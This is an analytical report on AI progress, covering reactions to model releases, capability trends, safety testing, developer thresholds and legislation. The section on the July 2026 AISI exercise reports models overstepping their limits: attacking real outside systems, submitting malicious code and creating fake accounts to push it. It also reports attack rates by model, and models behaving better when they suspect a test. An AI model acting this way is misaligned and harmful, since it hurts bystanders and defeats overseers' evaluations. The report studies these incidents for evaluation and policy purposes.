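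nostalgebraist (2020), who had used and written about GPT-2 a great deal, called the paper disappointing. GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2, and other groups had already built models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters. On many tasks, the gains from extra size had almost levelled off, and GPT-3 remained well behind smaller models that researchers had trained for the task in question. One reader replied that OpenAI had predicted in 2019 that the same design would become more capable and more general as it grew, and had now confirmed it.

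nostalgebraist agreed that GPT-3 continued existing trends, so the real disagreement was about whether an on-trend result is news. In 2020 it was, because nobody knew whether scaling would keep working. Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, says that many people had expected diminishing or even negative returns, and that most, Gwern included, were surprised when the gains continued. For someone with that expectation, GPT-3 should have changed the forecast a good deal, even though it didn't beat the trend. METR's later measurements put its time horizon at about nine seconds. Going from two seconds to nine in 15 months is a doubling every seven months or so, the same pace that Kwa and colleagues found for the whole period from 2019 to 2025.

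Interest grew once outsiders could try the model. Tech Brew's *GPT-3 Generates Hype in Closed Beta* (2020) reported in July that GPT-3 had captivated the tech community, though few people outside the industry had heard of it. One developer built an app in three hours that simulated conversations with historical figures, and another got the model to say that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. Sam Altman said the hype was "way too much".

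ChatGPT reversed this pattern when it launched on 30 November 2022. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it had adapted ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training early that year, using almost the same methods as for InstructGPT, an earlier model trained to follow instructions. According to a UBS study described in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023), ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after the launch, making it the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

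The people who built ChatGPT were as surprised as anyone, and OpenAI hadn't considered it a new kind of risk. Interviewed for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Jan Leike said ChatGPT wasn't fundamentally more capable than what OpenAI already had, and that programmers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. John Schulman said in the same article that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference, but that ChatGPT was easier to use and better at working out what people wanted.

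ChatGPT would therefore barely have registered on a chart of AI capabilities. The reaction was so large because most people's idea of AI was years out of date, and ChatGPT showed them several years of progress at once. Six months before the launch, Gwern had noted that the gap between the best AI and the AI people used was wider than it had been for a long time. Google's largest language model was vastly better than the chatbot on an Alexa speaker, but almost nobody could talk to it.

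The public correctly saw that there had been a lot of progress, but was mistaken about when it had happened. The reaction itself had large effects, as the biggest companies rushed to release their own models and Google merged its two AI laboratories. Gwern had predicted that these companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let people use such models directly, and later called this the most important mistake in the forecast. A forecaster could reasonably have ignored ChatGPT as evidence of what models could do, but not the money and competition that followed its release.

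The product also affected misuse. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues warned that an easy-to-use interface could let unskilled people use language models to do harm, and that it was hard to predict when one would appear. Clark thinks this is roughly what happened. The OpenAI team had imagined misuse by organisations as skilled as itself, but most of the annoying and disruptive uses came after simple interfaces appeared.

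### o1-preview, the leap that was missed

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Charts in the launch material showed the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rising steadily with more reinforcement learning, and also rising with more time to think. But the model was slow, and paying ChatGPT users could send it only a few dozen messages a week. Two months later, the main story in the press about AI progress was that scaling had hit a wall.

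Later analysis makes o1-preview look much more important. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a jump in scores, followed by faster improvement. By August 2025 the policy writer Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought that AI had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than it had from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

It would have been very hard to see this from the model's own scores. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, lists companies' reported benchmark results alongside METR's time horizons on its revised tasks:

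| Model | Released | GPQA (science) | SWE-bench Verified (software) | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 73% | 41% | 20 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated version | October 2024 | 67% | 49% | 21 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 78% | 41% | 39 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 83% | 69% | 120 minutes |

Six weeks after o1-preview, Anthropic released a model that matched its time horizon and beat its software score without that kind of reasoning training. The longer record didn't show a sudden jump either. GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes in March 2023, and from then until o1-preview the horizon doubled about every 234 days, a little slower than METR's long-run pace. METR hadn't yet published any time horizons, so nobody could look this up at the time.

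Nobody could have measured a faster pace of progress from one model, but a well-informed reader had some reason to expect it. OpenAI's charts suggested that companies had found a new way to turn computing power into better answers, and they had barely begun to use it. Gwern had already written in 2022 that getting models to reason in an "inner monologue" produced striking gains and that there were surely more to come. This evidence would have justified raising the probability of faster progress and watching the next two reasoning models closely.

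Reasoning models provided the evidence of acceleration. The time horizon grew almost sixfold in the seven months between o1-preview and o3, doubling every 84 days. Even after measuring o3, Kwa and colleagues said only that the trend "may have accelerated since 2024". The change may also have begun before o1-preview, since one of Epoch's two estimates dates it to April 2024, five months before any reasoning model came out.

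### DeepSeek R1

The public reacted to reasoning models in January 2025, when a different company released one. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download or use free in an app. A week later Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost 17% of its market value, almost $600 billion, in one day. After reading reports that DeepSeek had trained the model for about $6 million, investors worried that AI companies would need far fewer chips, and many commentators concluded that China had caught up.

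Mowshowitz describes R1 as a good but ordinary model, substantially behind the frontier, and lists several things that misled people. The app was clean and showed the model's reasoning as it worked, which helped it go viral. R1's unfamiliar writing style made it seem better than it was. DeepSeek also followed an approach that others had pioneered, and skipped safety testing and other time-consuming steps.

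OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning and offered the model only to paying users, so R1 was the first reasoning model that many people tried. Much of their astonishment was probably at reasoning itself, which OpenAI had introduced four months earlier.

 

The $6 million was the estimated cost of the final training run of V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from. It left out salaries, earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips, so it wasn't comparable with other companies' total spending.

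Even as the price of one training run, V3's cost was less surprising than it seemed. In June 2024 Clark had estimated that GPT-2, which cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, would now cost about $250. By that estimate, cheaper computing and better methods had together cut the cost 200-fold in five years, or nearly threefold a year. Altman had said that GPT-4, which finished training in 2022, cost more than $100 million. At Clark's rate, a model as good as GPT-4 would have cost about $8 million by the end of 2024. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek was probably ahead of this trend, but not by enough to justify a new view of the industry. The calculation is rough, since costs may not fall at the same rate for small and large models.

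The investors' inference was weak too. When training gets cheaper, a company can spend less, or it can spend the same and get a better model. OpenAI instead kept increasing its spending on research computing.

The claim that China had caught up also looked weak at first. By August 2025 DeepSeek still hadn't released a successor to R1, a delay Mowshowitz attributes to government pressure to use Chinese chips. R1 was good evidence for the narrower claim that a capable rival could reproduce a new training method within months. Anyone who had expected OpenAI's lead in reasoning to last for years should have changed their mind. METR added R1 to its time-horizon page on 6 March, more than five weeks after Nvidia's fall and too late to calm the market.

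### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations. The company said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It restricted access so that defenders would have time to fix them.

This resembled the GPT-2 launch, but the evidence was much stronger. Clark admits that OpenAI had done too few experiments in 2019 to support each of its warnings about misuse. Anthropic was describing things its model had already done, and the makers of the software could check the flaws themselves.

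Whether Mythos Preview was also a break in the general trend is a separate question, and one forecaster tried to answer it on the day of the launch. Donahue took 19 models that had both a METR time horizon and a general capability score, calculated in much the same way as the ECI from companies' own benchmark results. Donahue then fitted a line of the form

log(time horizon) = a + b × capability score

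and read off the horizon for Mythos Preview's score of 186.6. Opus 4.6, the previous leader, had scored 177.0. Donahue also tried curved lines, and predictions from single benchmarks:

| Method | Predicted 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 14 models since o1-preview, straight line | 16.4 hours |
| 14 models since o1-preview, quadratic curve | 16.1 hours |
| All 19 models, straight line | 15.9 hours |
| All 19 models, quadratic curve | 27.1 hours |
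| All 19 models, cubic curve | 7.7 hours |
| Six single benchmarks, median | 10.5 hours |

Donahue settled on about 16 hours because the straight and curved lines agreed for the models since o1-preview. When Donahue left out each of those models in turn and predicted it from the others, the typical error was 9 to 11%. That test was easier than predicting Mythos Preview, because most of the omitted models had others on both sides, while Mythos Preview was almost ten points beyond the end of the data.

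A month later METR estimated the horizon at 16 hours or more. METR's interval was so wide that it contained every prediction in the table except the cubic one, so the apparent match is weak evidence. The 80% horizon is a better check because it was well within the range of METR's tasks. The straight line since o1-preview predicted 2.7 hours, and METR measured 3.1.

The forecast's success shows that Mythos Preview's time horizon was about what its general ability implied, but not whether that ability had jumped, because the forecast used the capability score as an input. Donahue's scores allow a rough check. The leading score rose by about 38 points a year between o1-preview and Opus 4.6, so it should have risen about six points in the two months after Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview raised it by almost ten, which puts the model about a month ahead of the trend, or about two months if the trend starts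 at GPT-5. The time horizon suggests even less of a break from the trend, since Opus 4.6's 12 hours would have grown to between 16 and 17 by April at 131 days per doubling.

Anthropic's own index put Mythos Preview further above trend, but the company warned that the error bars were "quite large" and that few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the score precisely. In an internal survey, one of 18 staff thought the model could already stand in for an entry-level research scientist.

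So the model was probably a little ahead of the trend, though the size of any jump remains uncertain. Concern about its hacking didn't depend on a jump, because steady progress will also eventually produce a model that can find serious flaws cheaply. The first such model significantly changes the situation for defenders, even if the trend predicted it.

### What made reactions too strong or too weak

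The size of the public reaction depended more on who could use a model than on how capable it was. ChatGPT and R1 were free and easy to try, while GPT-3 was in a closed beta and o1-preview was slow and rationed. People compare a new model with the last AI they used, which may be years old, whereas someone following the trend compares it with the previous record. So when a product reaches a new audience, much of the surprise is at progress that specialists have already recorded.

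People also overreacted when claims came without a reference point. A training cost of six million dollars seems revolutionary compared with a technology company's annual budget, but much less so compared with the trend of falling training costs that Clark had published seven months earlier. A rough estimate against the trend takes little time. Donahue, for example, produced one for Mythos Preview on launch day. Restricted access makes the problem worse because outsiders can't test the claims. In 2019 this encouraged both exaggerated fear of GPT-2 and suspicion that OpenAI was just seeking publicity.

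People reacted too weakly to models that mattered mainly for their method. GPT-3 still lost to specialised models on many tasks, and o1-preview did no better on software than a conventional rival, but these scores were a poor guide to how much further each method could go. It would have been more useful to ask whether companies could apply ten or a hundred times as much computing power to the same method, and whether results were still improving as computing power increased. OpenAI's staff asked this about GPT-2 and answered correctly, but they then restricted a model too weak to do most of what they feared.

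## Deciding whether a particular model is dangerous

Someone deciding whether to release a model, or to let it work inside a company, can't treat a surprising model as probable noise and wait for the next one, as a forecaster can. If a model helps people break into widely used software, criminals who get hold of it can do harm whether or not it fits the trend, and even if later models don't match it. Tests of the model itself should therefore count most. The trend is mainly useful for deciding how large a safety margin to keep and how soon to test again.

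### One confirmed act and many clean tests

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models on a hacking exercise against a simulated network, with internet access left on and the models' hacking safeguards off. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the worst episode, in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval.

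AISI (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's count of 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, so the attempt was not an isolated case. According to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, the 19 actions occurred in ten runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

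The incident showed that this model would attack a bystander to finish a task, at least under those conditions, which people could reasonably have disputed before. Good behaviour by other models can't change that. The incident is much weaker evidence about how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use, where safeguards are on and few people ask for hacking.

A clean test can't prove the opposite. If a model fails on a fraction p of occasions and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

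(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model completes n trials without failing, its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. At that rate, it would have about a 5% chance of passing every trial. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be about 1%. A model with that rate would fail about 10,000 times a day if people gave it a million such tasks daily. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

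Failures this rare occur in practice. In a later simulated test by AISI, Mythos 5.1 attempted an attack in 0.3% of runs. If that is its true rate, a tester who ran 100 trials would have had a 74% chance of seeing no attempted attacks.

An attacker whose model succeeds once in a hundred tries has a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 independent tries. If failed tries have few consequences for the attacker, a success rate that would barely show on a benchmark can therefore be dangerous.

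Real trials are seldom fully independent. METR's repeated runs on the same task mostly gave the same result, so 300 runs of one scenario may provide little more evidence than a few. Testing many different scenarios is better, but a clean result still covers only the scenarios tested.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access. It found three cases of Claude breaking into real outside systems. But the search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case among them, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The second search is far stronger evidence that there are no other cases this serious, but Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in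 the first stage, so its blind spots could have affected the result.

Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that screen for misuse. Until someone found the gap, a lack of alarms would have seemed to show that the model wasn't being misused.

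When a developer can't rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, it can act as though the model has it. The developer then has to pay for safeguards that may turn out to be unnecessary. That seems right when the possible harm is very large, but it becomes expensive if tests are too weak to rule out danger in any model.

### How much warning the trend gives

A company that waits until a model crosses a threshold before preparing safeguards will be late. It needs a margin, and the trend shows how long the margin will last:

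warning time = doubling time × log₂(threshold / present horizon) − testing time − undisclosed progress

Suppose stronger safeguards are necessary at a time horizon of 32 hours, and the best model tested so far has a horizon of 16 hours. At METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months, the next model could reach the threshold in about 110 days.

Not all of that time is available. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model's time horizon. The company may also have improved its models since the version that outsiders tested. When METR published its judgement of Mythos 5.2, its observations were already 47 days old. Subtracting 14 days for testing and 47 for undisclosed progress leaves 49 days. Here is the same calculation for other doubling times:

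| Doubling time | Warning if the threshold is 2 times the present horizon | Warning if it is 4 times |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (METR's estimate since 2019) | 135 days | 331 days |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 70 days | 201 days |
| 110 days (November 2026) | 49 days | 159 days |

This still assumes the measured horizon is correct. An error of 1.5 times is ordinary for a single model. If the true horizon is longer by that factor, the company loses another 64 days at the fastest pace, and the smaller margin would have run out before anyone saw the test result. To keep six months of warning after all these deductions, a company would need to act while the threshold is still about seven times the present horizon.

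Testing on a fixed schedule also becomes less safe as progress gets faster. Three months between tests is less than half a doubling at the long-run pace, but more than 0.8 of a doubling at the November pace. Outside reviews take even longer. METR published its review of Anthropic's August risk report 113 days after 15 July, the date of the models it considered. That is a full doubling at the November pace.

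In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model without stronger safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. The distance needed depends on how fast capabilities are improving. A gap that would give a year's warning at the long-run rate of progress would give less than seven months at the rate METR measured in November, before subtracting any delays.

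Release dates are a poor schedule for testing because companies use their models internally first. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford's point that companies also run their models with vastly more computing power than the public can buy, so the same model can do more inside the company. Evaluators can instead assess companies over a set period, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* did in a pilot covering the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March.

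Outside testers also need access to the models. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, something it hadn't done before. AISI tested the model later, too late to inform the decision to release it.

### Developers' thresholds

Most of the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concern what a model can do. For example, a single model can cross the threshold for helping to make chemical or biological weapons, regardless of the pace of progress.

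The threshold for automated research uses both kinds of evidence. A model can cross it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The company can also cross it without any such model, if two conditions hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the earlier rate. The comparison is with both the rate the company would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
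- It is plausible that automation of AI research caused much of the doubling, so that further acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each triple, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the year's gain would be 81-fold. This is much harder to achieve than doubling researchers' productivity.

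OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, also covered both individual models and the trend across generations. A "High" capability called for safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one called for them during development too. For AI self-improvement, the Critical threshold could be met either by a model that was a superhuman research scientist or by a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it had taken in 2024, sustained for several months. This second threshold would be met much later than Anthropic's, because progress must already have sped up fivefold.

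OpenAI has acted on evidence about a single model. On 7 August 2026 it paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests showed significant progress in hacking and in coding by AI agents, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), which said the model had crossed the "critical" cybersecurity threshold. After an agent under test hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI also took a broader step because of that incident, saying on 18 August that it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research systems, as a later issue of *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported.

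Google DeepMind also sets separate thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels", for automating AI research and for accelerating it. It uses alert thresholds to show when a model is getting close to these levels. According to the forecaster FutureSearch, the company listed both levels as not reached for its Gemini 4 Argon model. As of October 2026, FutureSearch gave about a 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing an alert threshold for AI research by the end of 2027.

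Within weeks of that forecast, Anthropic declared that it had met its own acceleration threshold. The contrast may partly reflect a real difference between the companies, but they also define their thresholds differently. Whether a company has declared a threshold crossed is a poor basis for ranking its models against another company's, since a company that declares early may simply have set a lower threshold.

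### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A threshold is only as useful as the evidence a company uses to judge whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic publishes its evidence in periodic risk reports, and METR has reviewed two of them.

The first, from February 2026, argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion in May but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few people and loosely framed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

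METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It was reassured by its own tests and by the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any important field, both of which came after the model's release. These are good reasons to think the model was safe, but Anthropic didn't have them when it decided to release the model. The lack of reports is a kind of clean test, but it is weaker evidence about what a company might be doing privately.

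By the second report, in August, Anthropic could learn less from testing individual models. ai.rud.is points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests had become too easy to be informative. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, though with less conviction. According to *AI hallucinating misleading information*, it also found that its models were improving faster than a linear trend, but at less than twice the pace before AI helped.

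METR objected mainly to how Anthropic described AI's acceleration of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public wording with the private version that METR read. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but hadn't yet doubled its speed. Its central estimate in the private version was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

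METR was right to object. Even its own later estimate of the acceleration was far too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public wording was defensible as a statement of Anthropic's best guess, but it made a very close result sound clear. This mattered because the policy's threshold is also a factor of two.

METR nevertheless agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. It also thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because the threshold is meant to be crossed before a model becomes dangerous.

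### A threshold met on expectation

In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. METR then published its estimate that progress at the company had roughly doubled. After reading that estimate and the policy, Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the new filing, which based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and explicitly not on what the company had observed from current models. A day earlier, in the document accompanying Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner argues that the two statements are compatible, because the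 earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is going.

There is a strong practical case for letting a company treat a threshold as met on the basis of a forecast, because it can then begin improving its security before it has proof. Confirming a doubled pace of progress from scores alone takes at least two releases, and often more. By then, much of the safety margin would be gone.

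Outsiders can't easily check a company's expectation, particularly when the company has withheld most of the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold could forecast slightly slower progress, and nobody outside could show that it was wrong. Anthropic's declaration is more believable because it was an admission to investors that could have hurt the company, and it came soon after an outside assessment that supported it.

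Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped its earlier pledge to halt training at a threshold unless it could be sure of safety. One executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The current policy calls for ambitious security research, thorough logs of internal AI development, systematic checks on Claude's behaviour, and risk reports with outside review.

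### Whether behaviour follows a trend

AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of whether it will misbehave when it has the chance. Capability has grown steadily enough to extrapolate, but behaviour is harder to extrapolate because a company can change it a great deal from one model to the next by training them differently.

After the July incident, AISI gave the same test to eight models. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model had to solve a hacking challenge against a permitted target. They then measured how often it tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also read the models' reasoning to see why they stopped when they did:

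| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
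| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Attacks became more common with each of the three OpenAI models, but among Anthropic's models they rose sharply with Mythos 5 and then almost disappeared. A forecast extrapolated from Opus 4.8 would have been badly wrong about Mythos 5, and one extrapolated from both models would have been wrong about every later Claude model.

A model attacks only if it is both willing and able, so a weak model can have a low attack rate just because it gets stuck. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why attacks increased with capability. GPT-5.5's 0% attack rate is less reassuring than Opus 5's 1%, because GPT-5.5 mostly gave up over practical obstacles, and a more capable model with the same inclinations might have carried on. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because it often ran out of room to continue.

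The fall among newer Claude models would be very good news if better training caused it. But those models also suspected much more often that their behaviour was being tested, while Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. AISI says it can't confidently attribute the improvement to training rather than to this suspicion. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

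A different suspicion complicates GPT-6 Astra's result. In 89% of runs, it stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. A model that thinks no real people are involved may attack more readily than it would in real use, so 32% could be too high. Suspecting that someone is checking its behaviour may have the opposite effect and make a model behave better than it would in real use.

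In OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its permitted target and ranked as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results may be accurate for the situations they covered. Together they weaken the case for calling Astra safer in general and suggest that behaviour is too broad to summarise with one number per model, as people do with capability.

Asking models what they would do isn't a good substitute for testing them. When AISI recreated the July incident, six of the seven models it tested often continued the attack even though they said, when asked separately, that it would harm real people. Mythos 5 was the most persistent, and attacked in three of 25 runs even when its notes on the task explicitly prohibited it.

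In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that experience with earlier Claude models makes severe, undetected misalignment (a tendency to pursue harmful aims) unlikely in the newer ones. This is a reasonable starting point, but the company also acknowledges that a model's tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Mythos 5's result shows that sudden change is a practical concern.

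Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. One reason is that Mythos 5 gave the same excuse in July while attacking a real person. Good behaviour deserves much less weight when the model has recognised that it is being tested, no matter how many models in a row have shown it.

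## How governments react to releases, and rules built on the trend

Officials can comment on a new model within hours, but a law takes months or years to pass and often another year to take effect. Their reactions to DeepSeek R1, GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview show how much they read into a single release. Each release's effect on policy is harder to identify, because governments had already planned many of the measures that followed.

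### DeepSeek R1

On 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell, President Trump told House Republicans that R1 should be a "wake-up call" for American industry. He also called it a positive development because cheaper methods would save American companies money too. Two days later Howard Lutnick, his nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had relied on Nvidia's chips and that China should stop using American tools to compete with America.

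Some measures from those weeks were not responses to R1, despite their timing. The Biden administration had published its "diffusion rule", which limited exports of AI chips to most of the world, five days before R1 came out. Trump signed an order on AI three days after the release, but he had promised during his campaign to scrap Biden's AI policy.

Other measures were clearly responses to the release. On 29 January, Senator Josh Hawley proposed cutting off trade in AI technology with China. In early February, Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices, and two members of the US House proposed a similar ban. The device bans were mainly about where users' data would go, so they would have made as much sense for a weaker but equally popular model.

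The hardest case is the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence to sell it to China. Officials had discussed restricting the H20 before Trump took office, so R1 probably added pressure to an existing plan. In July the administration told Nvidia that it would allow sales again.

R1 was weak evidence about whether export controls work. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on Nvidia's H800 chips, which companies could legally sell to China until October 2023. R1's success therefore showed what a good team could do with chips the early rules allowed, but it was very little evidence about the later, stricter rules. People who wanted tighter controls and people who thought controls were useless both cited R1.

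### GPT-5

Two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said their proponents had expected one leading model to improve itself and leave the others behind, but the best models were clustering around similar scores. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and said it was now "effectively proven wrong".

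It is hard to find a government measure that GPT-5 caused. Two weeks before the launch, the administration had published its AI Action Plan, which favoured faster building and lighter regulation. It had also already reversed its policy on the H20 chip. The model seems to have made officials more confident in a policy they had already chosen.

The clustering Sacks pointed to is evidence against a single company pulling far ahead, but all the leading companies could still speed up together, so it doesn't show how fast the frontier is moving. Krishnan's conclusion was much too strong. The best-known scenario of a rapid takeoff, the AI Futures Project's AI 2027, put the fastest progress in 2027, so both its believers and its critics would have expected a model close to the trend line in August 2025. METR's estimate in November 2026 that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled is far more direct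 evidence, and it counts against Krishnan's conclusion.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Officials treated Mythos Preview as a danger in its own right. The week Anthropic announced it, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large American banks to warn them about the hacking risk. The UK's AISI tested the model and reported that it was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it did in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, which made it an easier target than a well-protected company.

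The announcement led directly to the meeting with the banks. AISI had been testing leading models for years, so its test was not a direct result of the announcement. But the test gave ministers a government body's own measurement of the ability that worried them, which they had lacked with R1 and GPT-5. Such a measurement is a sounder basis for a quick reaction than a stock price or the mood after a launch.

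Mythos Preview's influence on legislation is less clear. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill of 25 June that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. The release may have influenced this bill, which came after Mythos Preview but before the break-ins of July. Later sponsors mostly gave other reasons. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs complaining that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Her co-sponsor Don Beyer also cited recent incidents, along with experts' warnings, but neither of them mentioned Mythos Preview.

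According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), by December the Trump administration was in effect approving advanced models before their release. The July incidents had happened by then, so the new approach can't be attributed to one model.

### What triggers each rule

A model release triggers some laws and bills, while an incident or a set date triggers others. One draft would also let the government respond to the pace of AI progress.

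| Rule | Main trigger | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (US Senate) | A planned release, which would need approval | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act (US House) | Planned internal or public use, and the growth of capabilities | Discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | An emergency | Introduced in July |
| SB 53 (California) | A release or an incident | In force since January 2026 |
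| RAISE Act (New York) | An incident | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | The calendar, with annual audits from 2028 | Signed in July 2026 |

The table simplifies the state laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains that all three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. SB 53 has several triggers. A large developer has to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models used inside the company. New York will allow only 72 hours to report an incident.

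A rule that applies only at release doesn't cover what companies do with a model beforehand. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from a Chinese AI news outlet, describes three unreleased models that appear on charts Anthropic published in December. The latest, from November, scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. Under a rule like the MONITOR Act's, Anthropic would need approval to sell that model, but not to use it to speed up its own research. The SAFE draft covers this gap by having government evaluators test models before internal use as well.

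Audits at fixed intervals don't depend on a company's release decisions, but a year between audits is a long time when the frontier time horizon is growing about tenfold a year. An audit that examined only January's models would be badly out of date by December, though one that examined the company's procedures might still be useful.

Incident reports require no forecasting, but they come after the harm or near miss and help only if someone can act on them quickly. The AI Kill Switch Act is meant to make that possible. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under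 new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes.

### Limiting the rate of growth

The SAFE draft is the first American bill to address the trend directly. Hashim and colleagues quote a clause that would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also limit the inputs to development and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

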